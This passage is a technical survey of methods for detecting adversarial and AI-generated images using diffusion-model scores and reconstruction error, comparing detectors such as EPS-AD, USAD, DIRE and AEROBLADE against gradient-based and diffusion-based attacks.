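In 2021, Yoon and colleagues used a network with 29.7 million trainable weights, compared with roughly 250 in MagNet's autoencoder for photographs, and trained it to remove noise at 232 strengths. Like a diffusion model, the network estimates the score. By Tweedie's formula, the score's length is the reconstruction error divided by the noise variance σ², so a detector can threshold this length, called the score norm, without rebuilding the image.

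### A threshold on the score norm

Yoon and colleagues mainly wanted to repair attacked photographs. Adding noise of σ = 0.25 before the repair helped against strong attacks, but it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs from 90.6% to 86.1%, compared with 95.8% for the classifier with no repair at all. They therefore used the score norm as a switch. An image with a norm above 25.0 received the full noise, and any other image received only σ = 0.05. (Their network outputs the score multiplied by σ, so an image covered in Gaussian noise of any strength would have a norm of up to about √3,072 ≈ 55.)

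The switch worked well against an attacker who knew about the repair step and had a budget of 8/255, but did nothing to lower the score norm. Accuracy on clean photographs rose to 95.7%, and accuracy under attack fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%. The clean accuracy is hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which noise of 0.05 alone cut it to 93.4%, so the switch may have let some images skip the repair.

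Yoon and colleagues published histograms of the score norm under six attacks, but no AUC. Attacked images usually had higher norms than clean ones. Two "joint" attacks, the first designed with knowledge of this detector, largely removed the difference by targeting the score model as well as the classifier. At each step, one of them gave equal weight to the direction that confuses the classifier and the direction of the score. Following the score moves an image towards more probable inputs, where the norm is smaller.

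An attacker who evaded the switch would also face a weaker defence. When every image received noise of only 0.05, a strong attack reduced accuracy to 6%. Yoon and colleagues do not report how the switch performed against a joint attack, so the 69.9% is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knew about the switch.

### Averaging the score over noise levels

In 2023, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, reported that the norm of a single score depends too much on the noise level at which the detector computes it. They used diffusion models that take the noise level as an input, numbered from 1 to 1,000, whereas the network of Yoon and colleagues has no such input. Their remedy was to average the score over many levels. The expected perturbation score (EPS) of an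 image x is

S(x) = E_t [∇log p_t(x_t)], with x_t = γ_t x + σ_t z,

where t is a random level between 1 and a maximum T, z is Gaussian noise, and γ_t and σ_t set how much of the image and of the noise go into the mixture. In practice, the detector makes a noised copy of the image at each level, runs the network on every copy and averages the outputs.

The effect is visible in the AUCs for a single-step attack that limits the straight-line distance from the original image. Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs. The attacker did not know about the detector.

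| Noise level t, or maximum T | CIFAR-10, single norm | CIFAR-10, norm of average | ImageNet, single norm | ImageNet, norm of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.437 |
| 20 | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.883 | 0.748 |
| 50 | 0.759 | 0.992 | 0.731 | 0.819 |
| 100 | 0.622 | 0.989 | 0.596 | 0.819 |

Using level 50 instead of 5 for the single norm on CIFAR-10 would have removed nearly half of the detector's advantage over chance. The averaged norm hardly changes once T reaches 20 on CIFAR-10 or 50 on ImageNet.

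Averaging the scores of several noisy copies helps partly because the added noise cancels out. Suppose an attack changes every value of a 3,072-value image by its full budget of 4/255, in a direction off the manifold, and the tester adds noise of σ = 0.05. For an ideal denoiser, the added noise contributes about √3,072/0.05 ≈ 1,109 to the length of the score, and the attack contributes about 0.87/0.05² ≈ 348. The two are nearly at right angles, so the attacked image's score has a length of about 1,162, only 5% more than a clean image's. Averaging the scores of 20 noisy copies leaves the attack's contribution at 348 but reduces the noise's to about 248. The attacked image's averaged score has a length of about 427, 72% more than the clean image's. As in the earlier example of the line, the detector must average the scores before it measures the length.

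Zhang and colleagues give a different justification, which assumes the data come from a single round Gaussian. If the noised data at level t have variance v_t in each coordinate, a perturbation δ shifts the score by about −δ/v_t, while scores naturally vary by about 1/√v_t. Relative to that variation, the shift is about δ/√v_t in size. By their formulas, the averaged score gives a value between those for the best and worst single levels. Averaging therefore protects a defender who doesn't know which level is best, but it can't outperform that level.

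The ImageNet results fit this description, since the best single norm (AUC 0.883) beat the best averaged norm (0.819). But the theory also implies that detection works best with the least noise, and the single norm on ImageNet did no better than chance at noise level 1. This is probably because real networks estimate the score poorly at very low noise, which the theory leaves out. The theory also doesn't explain why the averaged norm had an AUC of 0.225 on ImageNet when T was 1, which means attacked images usually had smaller norms than clean ones.

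### Using the direction of the score

A norm discards the direction of the score. Zhang and colleagues' full detector, EPS-AD, keeps it by comparing the test image's averaged score with those of n clean images. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of points are:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y)),

where y is the test image, the xᵢ are the clean ones, and k is a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2h²), where h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The first term is the same for every test image and the last is always 1, so only the middle term affects the ranking. An image gets a high detection score if its averaged score has little in common with those of clean images.

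On CIFAR-10, EPS-AD had AUCs of at least 0.999 against twelve attacks at a budget of 4/255. The single norm was already good there, with a minimum of 0.967. ImageNet was a harder test:

| Attack on ImageNet | Budget | Single norm | Norm of average | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 4/255 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4/255 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks | 4/255 | 0.915 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
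| Projected gradient descent | 1/255 | 0.535 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1/255 | 0.535 | 0.617 | 0.955 |
| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 0.535 | 0.611 | 0.994 |

Each AUC comes from 500 attacked and 500 clean images, compared with eight of each in the robot study. If the detector flags none of 500 clean images, its true false-positive rate is probably below 0.6%, but Zhang and colleagues do not report detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. They describe AutoAttack as "adaptive", but it adapts only to the classifier, not to the detector, so none of the attacks in the table came from an informed attacker.

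The jump from about 0.6 to over 0.95 at the smallest budget came from training as well as averaging. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as part of the kernel, using 10,000 clean images and 10,000 images from each of two single-step attacks at a budget of 1/255. EPS-AD therefore needs examples of attacks, unlike the two norms, and its success shows that different kinds of attacks leave similar traces in the score. The score is still essential. When they applied the method to raw images instead, the AUC at a budget of 4/255 fell from 1.000 to about 0.71.

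Adding noise to the image mattered less. At a budget of 1/255 on ImageNet, running the network at all the noise levels on the image without added noise gave an average AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.984 on noised copies. The robot detector of Chen and colleagues resembles the version without added noise, since its published algorithm adds none, but it averages lengths and has no trained kernel.

Zhang and colleagues also used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to detect attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs. At a budget of 2/255, the AUCs ranged from 0.966 to 0.999, about as high as with a model trained on CIFAR-10. Their detector probably responds to something that nearly all photographs share, such as the lack of a faint pattern across neighbouring pixels, because a detector that measured distance from the CIFAR-10 manifold in particular should have done worse with the ImageNet model. Responding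 to such a shared property is enough to catch ordinary attacks, but it gives little reason to expect the detector to catch an altered photograph with natural-looking fine detail.

### An informed attack that did worse than no attack

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to EPS-AD. The attacker ran projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 and maximised

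classifier's error − α × MMD².

With α = 0, the attack fooled the classifier 96% of the time and the detector's AUC was 1.000. The AUC fell to 0.935 at α = 10⁻⁵ and to 0.915 at α = 1, where the attack succeeded only 4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detector is robust, because making an attacked image resemble clean ones also makes it less likely to fool the classifier.

The last result suggests that the search failed. If the attacker left every photograph unchanged, the detector's AUC would be 0.5, since the supposedly attacked images would be ordinary clean ones. At α = 1, the attacker gave up nearly all success in fooling the classifier to avoid detection, yet the images were still far easier to detect than unchanged ones. One plausible cause is that Zhang and colleagues' attacks take only five steps by default, and the usual form of projected gradient descent moves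 every pixel by the full step size even when a smaller move would be better. Another is that the detector's random noise makes the gradient unreliable unless the attacker averages over many draws.

Like the robot study, the experiment gives an AUC for each weight instead of the share of attacks that achieve both goals. Zhang and colleagues report the success rate only for the two extreme weights, so readers cannot estimate that share, even roughly, for the weights in between. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues described EPS-AD as vulnerable to adaptive attacks designed for diffusion models, citing two earlier papers.

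### Searching for noise that reproduces the image

Another detector, *DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023), uses reconstruction error directly. It generates an image G(z) from random noise z with a diffusion model and measures the squared difference between G(z) and the suspect image. It then adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce the difference and repeats the process, usually for about five rounds. Because the model was trained only on clean images, it should reproduce an attacked image less accurately, so a large remaining difference is a sign of an attack.

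The AUC was between 0.99 and 1 for five attacks: the single-step attack, projected gradient descent with and without averaging over randomness, AutoAttack, and Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's output probabilities. Silva and colleagues exclude DeepFool and Elastic Net from that range. Both look for a small change just big enough to fool the classifier, and Elastic Net penalises the L1 distance, as does the attack Lu and colleagues used to bypass MagNet.

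These results are much weaker evidence about photographs than Zhang and colleagues' results. Silva and colleagues worked with MNIST digits and a similar set of handwritten Japanese characters, and they do not state how many images they used to compute the AUCs. For at least three of the five attacks with high AUCs, the budget on MNIST was 0.3, about 19 times as large as 4/255. Silva and colleagues call most of the attacks "white-box", meaning that the attacker knew the classifier, but no attacker took the detector into account.

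The attacks that were hardest to detect were among the easiest to repair. Given the reconstruction instead of the attacked digit, the classifier was 98% accurate for DeepFool and 96% for Elastic Net, compared with 90% for the single-step attack. In MagNet, too, the reformer corrected small changes while the detectors caught larger ones. A system with only the detector would lack the part of the defence that works against small changes.

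### The noise level again in 2025

Research on repairing images returned to the score norm in 2025 with *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues. They found that the norm is sensitive to the noise level at which the score network evaluates it. Two levels can give inconsistent norms for the same image, and the best level differs between images. To choose the right level, a defender would already need to know how badly the image had been altered, which is what the norm is meant to measure. To avoid this problem, Sun and colleagues used EPS with a maximum level of 20. When they tried a single norm instead, their method repaired fewer attacked images correctly.

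This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results from two years earlier, but it is not fully independent support, because Feng Liu of the University of Melbourne is an author of both papers. Sun and colleagues also found that, on a batch of CIFAR-10 images, the score norm rose steadily as the attacker's perturbation budget grew from 0 to 8/255. The norm therefore indicates roughly how strong an attack is, as well as whether there is one.

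Sun and colleagues used that information much as Yoon and colleagues had, but replaced the threshold switch with a smooth curve. An image whose norm equals the average for 5,000 clean images receives about half the maximum noise before repair, and images with higher norms receive more. On CIFAR-10, this raised one existing method's accuracy on clean images from 89.7% to 93.3%. Under an attack that took the whole procedure into account, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy went from 48.0% to 48.6%, which is within the variation between runs.

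The attacker in that test gained no clear advantage from being able to use the gradient of the step that sets the noise. This result is more encouraging than anything Yoon and colleagues reported for their switch. But the test measured repair, with no detection rate or AUC, and more than half of the attacked images were still mislabelled afterwards. The reliable benefit was recognising clean images and leaving them mostly unchanged.

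### Testing batches without a diffusion model

USAD, the batch test mentioned earlier, is the most recent detector in this line of work and needs no diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues apply it to the classifier's internal features. They argue that MMD, the measure EPS-AD uses, mainly detects a shift in the features' average and can miss a change in their spread.

USAD uses a kernel to measure the spread V of a set of images. For a Gaussian kernel, V is 1 minus the average similarity between the features of two different images in the set. The first test statistic is (V_clean − V_batch)². For the second, USAD adds Gaussian noise to each image several times, records how the classifier's features vary in response, and applies an MMD to these patterns of variation. It then combines the two statistics, giving less weight to what they have in common.

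The results take the form of detection rates for whole batches, with a threshold that lets about 5% of clean batches raise an alarm, so they are not comparable with the AUCs above. Against ordinary projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, USAD detected every batch of ten attacked images, while the best MMD-based competitor detected 75%. Zhou and colleagues then tested informed attackers, who tried to fool the classifier while lowering whichever statistic the defender used:

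| Attacked images in the batch | USAD | Spread alone | Response to noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 19% | 39% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 33% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 61% | 91% |

The spread statistic caught every batch in these tests when the attacker didn't try to evade it, but an attacker who knows about it can remove most of its value in small batches. The combination resisted evasion far better than either part alone. That may be because suppressing both signals at once is difficult, or because a formula with several goals is hard to optimise, as Tramèr and colleagues found with other defences. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and they measure only detection, not how many images still fooled the classifier.

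An attacker could also mix altered images with ordinary ones. When 10 images in a batch of 50 were attacked without any attempt to evade detection, USAD detected 35% of batches, while the spread statistic alone detected 78%. With 20 attacked images, USAD detected 90%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate as the attacked share approaches zero. The test is therefore unlikely to catch a single altered photograph among many ordinary ones, and an alarm does not identify which image caused it. Zhou and colleagues regard detectors that judge one image at a time, such as EPS-AD, as complementary, and did not compare USAD with EPS-AD directly.

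## Adversarial images made by generative models

In nearly all the tests on photographs so far, the attacker followed the classifier's gradient pixel by pixel, with no constraint to keep the result looking like a photograph. An attacker can add that constraint by making or editing the image with a generative model. EPS-AD, the diffusion-based detector from the previous section, does much worse on these images, and it ranks those from one such attack as more normal than real photographs.

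### From on-manifold examples to diffusion attacks

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) separates ordinary adversarial examples from "on-manifold" ones. Its experiments confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They also showed that adversarial examples exist on the manifold, and that an attacker can find them even with a generative model that only approximates it. Classifiers that were more robust to on-manifold examples were also more accurate on new data, so these examples resemble the mistakes classifiers normally make on unfamiliar images.

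Later attacks use stronger generative models. Some use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. Others use diffusion models. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) presents Diff-PGD, a modified form of projected gradient descent. At each step, Diff-PGD adds noise to the altered image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and gives the cleaned copy to the classifier. It then follows the gradient back through the denoising to update the altered image. Changes that the denoiser removes don't help fool the classifier, so the search favours changes that survive denoising.

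Diff-PGD produces an altered image, which stays within the perturbation budget, and a cleaned copy of that image, which Xue and colleagues describe as both realistic and adversarial.

Diff-Attack does not limit how much the pixels can change. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such adversarial images on people, the attack edits a diffusion model's compressed version of the image. It preserves the visible structure by using the model's attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to each other and to a text description.

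### The comparison on ImageNet100

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, tested nine detectors on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet. CDA, TTP and M3D are GAN-based attacks. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, and the budget was 4/255 for every attack that has one. The figures are AUCs:

| Detector | Eight gradient attacks | CDA | TTP | M3D | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD |
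|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.894–0.978 | – | – | – | – | – |
| LiBRe | 0.857–0.955 | – | – | – | – | – |
| CNN-Detection | – | 0.705 | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.396 | 0.526 |
| LGrad | – | 0.614 | 0.608 | 0.607 | 0.559 | 0.584 |
| Universal-Detector | – | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.920 | 0.553 |
| DIRE | – | 0.898 | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| SPAD | 0.981–0.989 | 0.939 | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.888 |
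| EPS-AD | 0.992–1.000 | 0.967 | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.470 | 0.151 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.986–0.994 | 0.988 | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.922 |

CNN-Detection, LGrad, Universal-Detector and DIRE were built to recognise AI-generated images. DIRE, which also relies on how well a diffusion model reproduces an image, gave the most consistent results of the four.

EPS-AD's scores on gradient attacks agree with those its designers reported, so its poor results on the generative attacks probably don't come from a faulty setup. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 attacked images for each gradient attack, with an equal number of clean images, but they don't state how many images they used for the generative attacks. EPS-AD was also slow, taking about 397 seconds to process 100 images, compared with about 5 seconds for Perturbation Forgery.

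Perturbation Forgery is Wang and colleagues' own method, and SPAD is an earlier detector with the same lead author. Perturbation Forgery is an ordinary image classifier trained to separate clean photographs from imitation attacks. To make the imitations, Wang and colleagues measured the average and spread of the noise from a single-step gradient attack, varied both at random, and drew new noise using the varied values. They kept the noise only in small, detailed parts of the image, where they had observed that generative attacks concentrate their changes. This prepared the detector for generative attacks without training it on real ones. EPS-AD's designers, by contrast, trained part of their detector on gradient attacks that alter the whole image.

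The test against an informed attacker was narrow. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues ran gradient attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector, Perturbation Forgery, and the detector's AUC was between 0.902 and 0.918. They tried only equal weights for the two goals. They report no generative attack that took the detector into account, and they do not give the share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

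### Whether localised changes explain the failures

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures of EPS-AD and similar detectors to uneven noise, which is strong in detailed or eye-catching areas and weak in the background. One of their own experiments supports this. They retrained Perturbation Forgery without the filter that confines the imitation noise to fine detail, so that it learned from denser noise:

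| Detector | CDA | TTP | M3D | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation Forgery without the filter | 0.987 | 0.724 | 0.698 | 0.523 | 0.555 |
| EPS-AD | 0.967 | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.470 | 0.151 |

The two detectors work very differently, but their results on the first four attacks are nearly the same. Both did well on CDA, whose changes cover more of the image, and did no better than about chance on Diff-Attack. Training on dense noise may therefore account for much of EPS-AD's weakness on these four attacks.

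It can't be the whole explanation, because EPS-AD can detect some very localised changes. On photographs of faces, it had AUCs of 0.946 for adversarial stickers, 0.926 for glasses and 0.958 for masks. Those objects change their part of the image far more than a 4/255 perturbation does, so a change probably has to be both small and localised for EPS-AD to miss it. Even then, missing the change completely would give an AUC of 0.5, so Diff-PGD's 0.151 must have another cause.

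### What an AUC of 0.151 means for a defender

An attacked image from Diff-PGD gets a higher detection score than a random clean photograph only 15.1% of the time. Even if the test used only 20 images of each kind, that would be nearly four standard errors below 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

If the clean and attacked scores follow normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of clean photographs would catch only about 0.1% of the attacked images, whereas flagging images at random would catch 5%. A defender who knew that attacked images tend to score lower than clean ones could instead flag any image scoring in the range of the lowest 5% of clean scores, and catch about 43%. A two-sided threshold with the same false-alarm rate would catch about 31% and still work well against gradient attacks. It would do little against Diff-Attack if those images' scores are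 spread much like clean ones, as the AUC of 0.470 suggests.

The spread statistic in the batch test USAD is also two-sided, because Zhou and colleagues expect attacks to make the classifier's features either more or less spread out than they are for clean inputs.

EPS-AD can rate an attacked image as more normal than a real photograph because it measures how closely the image's averaged score (a score is the gradient of the log density) resembles those of clean images. Suppose the averaged scores of clean photographs all lie about the same distance R from their common centre. In a space with many dimensions, two of them are typically about 1.4R apart. An image whose averaged score lies at the centre is only about R from each of them, so by this measure it is closer to the clean photographs than they are to one another.

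### Whether the diffusion model smooths the image

The reversal may occur because Diff-PGD's diffusion model removes irregularities found in real photographs, such as sensor grain. The resulting image would then lie in a region of higher density than a typical photograph and leave a denoiser less to remove. This is an inference from how the attack works, as Wang and colleagues do not discuss why the AUC falls below one half.

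The example of the line shows how this could happen. With data of thickness 0.02 and a noise level of 0.1, the ideal denoiser moves the clean point (1, 0.02) by 0.022. Suppose an attacker shifts the point along the line to (1.5, 0.02) and then passes it through the denoiser, which returns about (1.485, 0.001). A second pass moves it by only 0.015, so the attacked point looks more normal than the clean point, although it lies about half a unit away.

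A diffusion model, however, applies this denoiser in many small steps rather than once. The steps are meant to produce a typical image, including its grain. If the model did this perfectly, its images would get the same detection scores as photographs, for an AUC of about 0.5. Smoothing can explain the AUC of 0.151 only if the real model's images are smoother than photographs. That is plausible for Diff-PGD, because Xue and colleagues save time by taking a few large denoising steps (four in one example), and each resembles the single pass on the line.

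Two other points weaken the smoothing explanation. Diff-Attack also uses a diffusion model, yet its AUC was close to one half. The decoder that turns its compressed images back into pixels may leave traces that offset any smoothing, but nobody has shown that it does. Wang and colleagues also do not specify which of Diff-PGD's two output images they tested. Smoothing would explain the low detection scores well if they tested the cleaned copy, which has just come out of the denoiser, but less well if they tested the altered image, which has not been through the final denoising.

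DIRE's AUC of 0.914 on the same attack is consistent with smoothing but doesn't confirm it. Images made by a diffusion model usually have smaller reconstruction errors than photographs, and DIRE's classifier learns to detect generated images from that difference. But DIRE did about as well on the GAN attacks, where EPS-AD's scores were not reversed, so its results may depend on other differences.

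To settle the question, a tester could pass clean photographs through Diff-PGD's diffusion model without attacking them and then run EPS-AD on the results. An AUC near 0.15 would mean that the processing causes the reversal, while one near 0.5 would suggest that the attack does.

### False frames for a game-playing agent

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, an attack on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards. The attacked agents play video games or drive a simulated car from camera images. SHIFT replaces the true image with one that a diffusion model generates from the preceding images and actions. While the model removes noise, the attacker steers it towards images that lead the agent to choose a bad action.

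SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and changes what matters for the decision. In the driving simulator, it removed pedestrians and bicycles from a crosswalk. SHIFT-I starts from the false images the agent has already seen and continues the sequence. In the simulator, it made the car seem to have already crossed. Both versions produce plausible but false scenes, which the attacker of the robot world model failed to produce when steering between scenes.

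The attack also targets reconstruction error directly. Sun and colleagues call an image realistic if it lies within a set distance of the images that the game can produce. They approximate that distance by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on clean images, and reduce this error at each step of generation. In the game *Freeway*, where the agent guides a character across a busy road, they tested several attacks on an agent with a diffusion-based defence:

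| Attack | Reconstruction error | Two frame-to-frame detectors | Agent's game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 1/255 | 3.45 | missed by both | 30.0 |
| Projected gradient descent, 15/255 | 4.36 | flagged by both | 29.0 |
| MinBest, a gradient attack, 1/255 | 3.45 | flagged by both | 30.2 |
| Rotation by one degree | 6.41 | missed by both | 27.2 |
| SHIFT-O | 1.02 | missed by both | 21.8 |
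| SHIFT-I | 1.05 | missed by both | 10.6 |

An undefended agent scores 34.1 when nobody attacks it. SHIFT-I did the most damage, with less than a third of the reconstruction error of the weakest gradient attacks. The errors were measured with the same autoencoder that guided the attack, so they show that an informed attacker can satisfy one particular detector. Another autoencoder might give different results. Sun and colleagues also don't report the error for clean frames, so readers can't tell whether SHIFT's frames are about as normal as clean frames by this measure or even more normal, as Diff-PGD's images were under EPS-AD.

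The frame-to-frame detectors measure how much the image changes between frames and compare this with clean play. Sun and colleagues report only whether each attack was detected, without detection or false-alarm rates. SHIFT-O may have narrowly escaped detection, since its average change between frames was slightly larger than that of the MinBest attack in the table, which both detectors flagged.

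They also tried DIRE, training its classifier on clean frames and ordinary diffusion outputs. These are the shares of generated frames that it flagged:

| Game | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I | Ordinary diffusion outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 3.2% | 3.6% | 97.6% |
| *Freeway* | 4.2% | 4.7% | 95.5% |

SHIFT's frames also come from a diffusion model, yet DIRE missed nearly all of them. Sun and colleagues conjecture that steering the model towards harmful frames pushes the frames off the model's manifold, which raises their reconstruction error to the level of real frames. If so, adversarial guidance can cancel the smoothing that a diffusion model might otherwise cause. They do not publish the diffusion reconstruction errors that would test this, or the share of real frames that DIRE flagged. The result is consistent with DIRE's AUC of about 0.91 on altered photographs, because a detector can rank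 images well and still miss most attacks if its threshold is badly placed.

The denoising defence DMBP, which uses a diffusion model and the preceding frames to recover the true image, did not restore safe play. In the driving simulator, the undefended agent scored 40.3 without an attack. With DMBP, the agent scored 20.8 under SHIFT-O and 6.2 under SHIFT-I. A denoiser can remove a pattern that doesn't belong in an image, but it is unlikely to put back a missing pedestrian when the image looks natural without one.

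The attacker in these tests had strong advantages, including access to the agent's decision rule, its defences and every true image as it arrived. SHIFT's false image sequences might also be detectable without measuring reconstruction error. According to Sun and colleagues, the agent could detect SHIFT-I if it saw even one true image before the attack succeeded, because that image wouldn't match the false sequence. SHIFT-O stays closer to the real scene, but it can make an object vanish abruptly, which a detector with enough information about the scene might detect.

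## Recognising AI-generated images by how well a model reproduces them

A generative model usually reproduces its own images more accurately than photographs. Detectors of AI-generated images therefore treat a low reconstruction error as evidence that an image is fake, whereas detectors of adversarial inputs look for a high one. Jiang and colleagues trace the approach to *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2023).

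A low error means that the input resembles the model's own output, and whether that is good depends on the defender's goal. It is a good sign in the robot detector of Chen and colleagues, because a planner can trust the futures the model naturally predicts. For someone checking whether a picture is genuine, it is evidence that the picture was AI-generated.

Whether high or low error indicates generated content also depends on which images the model was trained to produce. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, used part of the image generator Stable Diffusion to reconstruct photographs in which the same generator had filled in a rectangle. The error was noticeably lower inside the rectangle. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Forgeries via Iterative Manifold Deviation Amplification*, look for the same kind of edit with a model trained only on real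 images, so they expect a high error in the edited region. Their system passes the errors to a second network trained on labelled forgeries, so its success doesn't show that high error alone would be enough to find the edit.

### DIRE and the file-format problem

DIRE sends an image through a diffusion model twice. The first pass, called inversion, runs the generating process backwards in 20 steps until the image has become a pattern of noise. The second pass runs the process forwards again and produces a reconstruction. The result is a map of absolute differences, one for each pixel value:

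DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|,

where I is the inversion and R the reconstruction. An image classifier then learns to tell the maps of photographs from those of generated images. If the steps were small enough, R would undo I exactly for any image, including a photograph. DIRE therefore relies on the errors that build up over 20 coarse steps being larger for photographs.

Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 40,000 photographs of bedrooms and 40,000 images of bedrooms generated by ADM, a diffusion model. Its average accuracy on images from eight diffusion models was 99.9%. The best competing detector trained on the same images reached 91.6%.

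Ricker and colleagues traced this result to an accident of storage. The published error maps of photographs were JPEG files, whose compression leaves faint traces, while those of generated images were PNG files, which lose nothing. They ran the published classifier on four sets of maps:

| Maps labelled "real" | Maps labelled "fake" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, JPEG | Generated images, PNG | 100% |
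| Photographs, JPEG | Generated images, JPEG | 50% |
| Generated images, PNG | Generated images, PNG | 50% |
| Generated images, JPEG | Generated images, PNG | 99.9% |

Every image in the last row was generated, but the classifier still separated the two halves almost perfectly by file format. On new images, none of which had compressed maps, it labelled nearly all of them fake. As with the blood test of Kolev and colleagues, the high accuracy came from an irrelevant difference between the groups.

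The finding discredits the published classifier but not necessarily the idea behind it. Jiang and colleagues trained their own versions of DIRE, which were almost always right on images from the generator used in training but much worse on images from some other generators. Jiang and colleagues don't mention matching the file formats, so part of that accuracy could also come from format differences. The same doubt applies to DIRE's AUCs of about 0.91 on adversarial images, reported in the previous section.

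### LaRE²: one denoising step

DIRE takes more than two seconds per image. *LaRE²* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2024) cuts the time to about an eighth by denoising a compressed version of the image only once. It uses Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a short list of numbers called the latent. An autoencoder then expands the finished latent into a picture.

The first section described the error that LaRE² measures. For an image with latent z, added noise ε and a network ε_θ that predicts the noise, it is

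LaRE(x) = average over ε of [ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ·z + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, t)]²,

where t is the noise level and ᾱ the share of the latent's variance that remains at that level. The square applies to each number separately, so the result is a map of errors. Luo and colleagues average over four draws of noise. In a comparison of 1,000 photographs with 1,000 generated images, the average error was higher for the photographs at every noise level.

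They feed the image itself to a classifier and use the error map to determine which regions get more weight, rather than thresholding the error. To test the classifier on unfamiliar generators, they trained eight versions, each on images from one generator, and ran every version on images from all eight. The average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 67.2% for DIRE.

Another experiment suggests that reconstruction error is the weaker part of the system. Luo and colleagues trained on images from one version of Stable Diffusion and again tested on all eight generators. Accuracy was 73.1% for a classifier given only the image, 66.2% for one given only the error map, and 84.5% for the full system, which combines them. On these figures, the error map is clearly useful, but it works better when it guides the classifier's use of the image than when it replaces the image.

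### AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD: the autoencoder alone

AEROBLADE leaves out the denoiser and the trained classifier. It passes the image through a latent diffusion model's encoder E and decoder D and measures how far the output is from the input. Since the examiner doesn't know which generator to suspect, it tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error:

Δ(x) = minᵢ d(x, Dᵢ(Eᵢ(x))).

An image is labelled fake if Δ is below a threshold. The distance d is usually LPIPS, which feeds both images to a classifier and compares the classifier's internal values.

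The off-manifold idea is better justified here than anywhere else in the subject. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, but Stable Diffusion's latent for it contains only 4,096, so every image the decoder can produce lies on a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions. A generated image starts on that surface, apart from rounding, while a photograph is almost never on it.

Ricker and colleagues tested AEROBLADE on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected between 96.3% and 99.9% of the generated images, depending on the generator. They also measured average precision, the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold loosens. The mean was 0.992, while guessing would give 0.5.

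Detection depends heavily on both the autoencoder and the distance measure. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, the average precision was 0.992 with the matching autoencoder and 0.543 with that of Kandinsky, another generator. Replacing LPIPS with the mean squared difference between pixels gave an average precision of 0.534 on the same images. Midjourney's autoencoder is not public, but detection of Midjourney images was almost perfect with Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder, which suggests that the two autoencoders are similar.

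Ricker and colleagues also added part of the diffusion process to the reconstruction. One or two steps made almost no difference, and more steps made detection worse. AEROBLADE's success is therefore evidence about autoencoders, and provides little evidence about whether a denoiser can recognise generated images.

Choi, Lee and colleagues designed two successors. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy, so that the result depends mainly on fine detail:

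HFI(x) = d(x, AE(x)) − d(F(x), AE(F(x))),

where AE is the autoencoder and F a slight blur. Autoencoders have the most trouble with the fine detail of photographs, so this difference should be larger for a photograph than for a fake.

RDD adds a comparison with a rotated copy. Turning a photograph by 90 degrees barely changes how well the autoencoder rebuilds it, whereas turning a generated image takes it away from what the decoder naturally produces and makes it harder to rebuild. RDD combines this with the blurring idea into an image score, S_image. It can also run the generator's denoiser on the latent and on a rotated latent, which gives a second score, S_latent. The full detection score is

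RDD(x) = S_image(x) × S_latent(E(x))².

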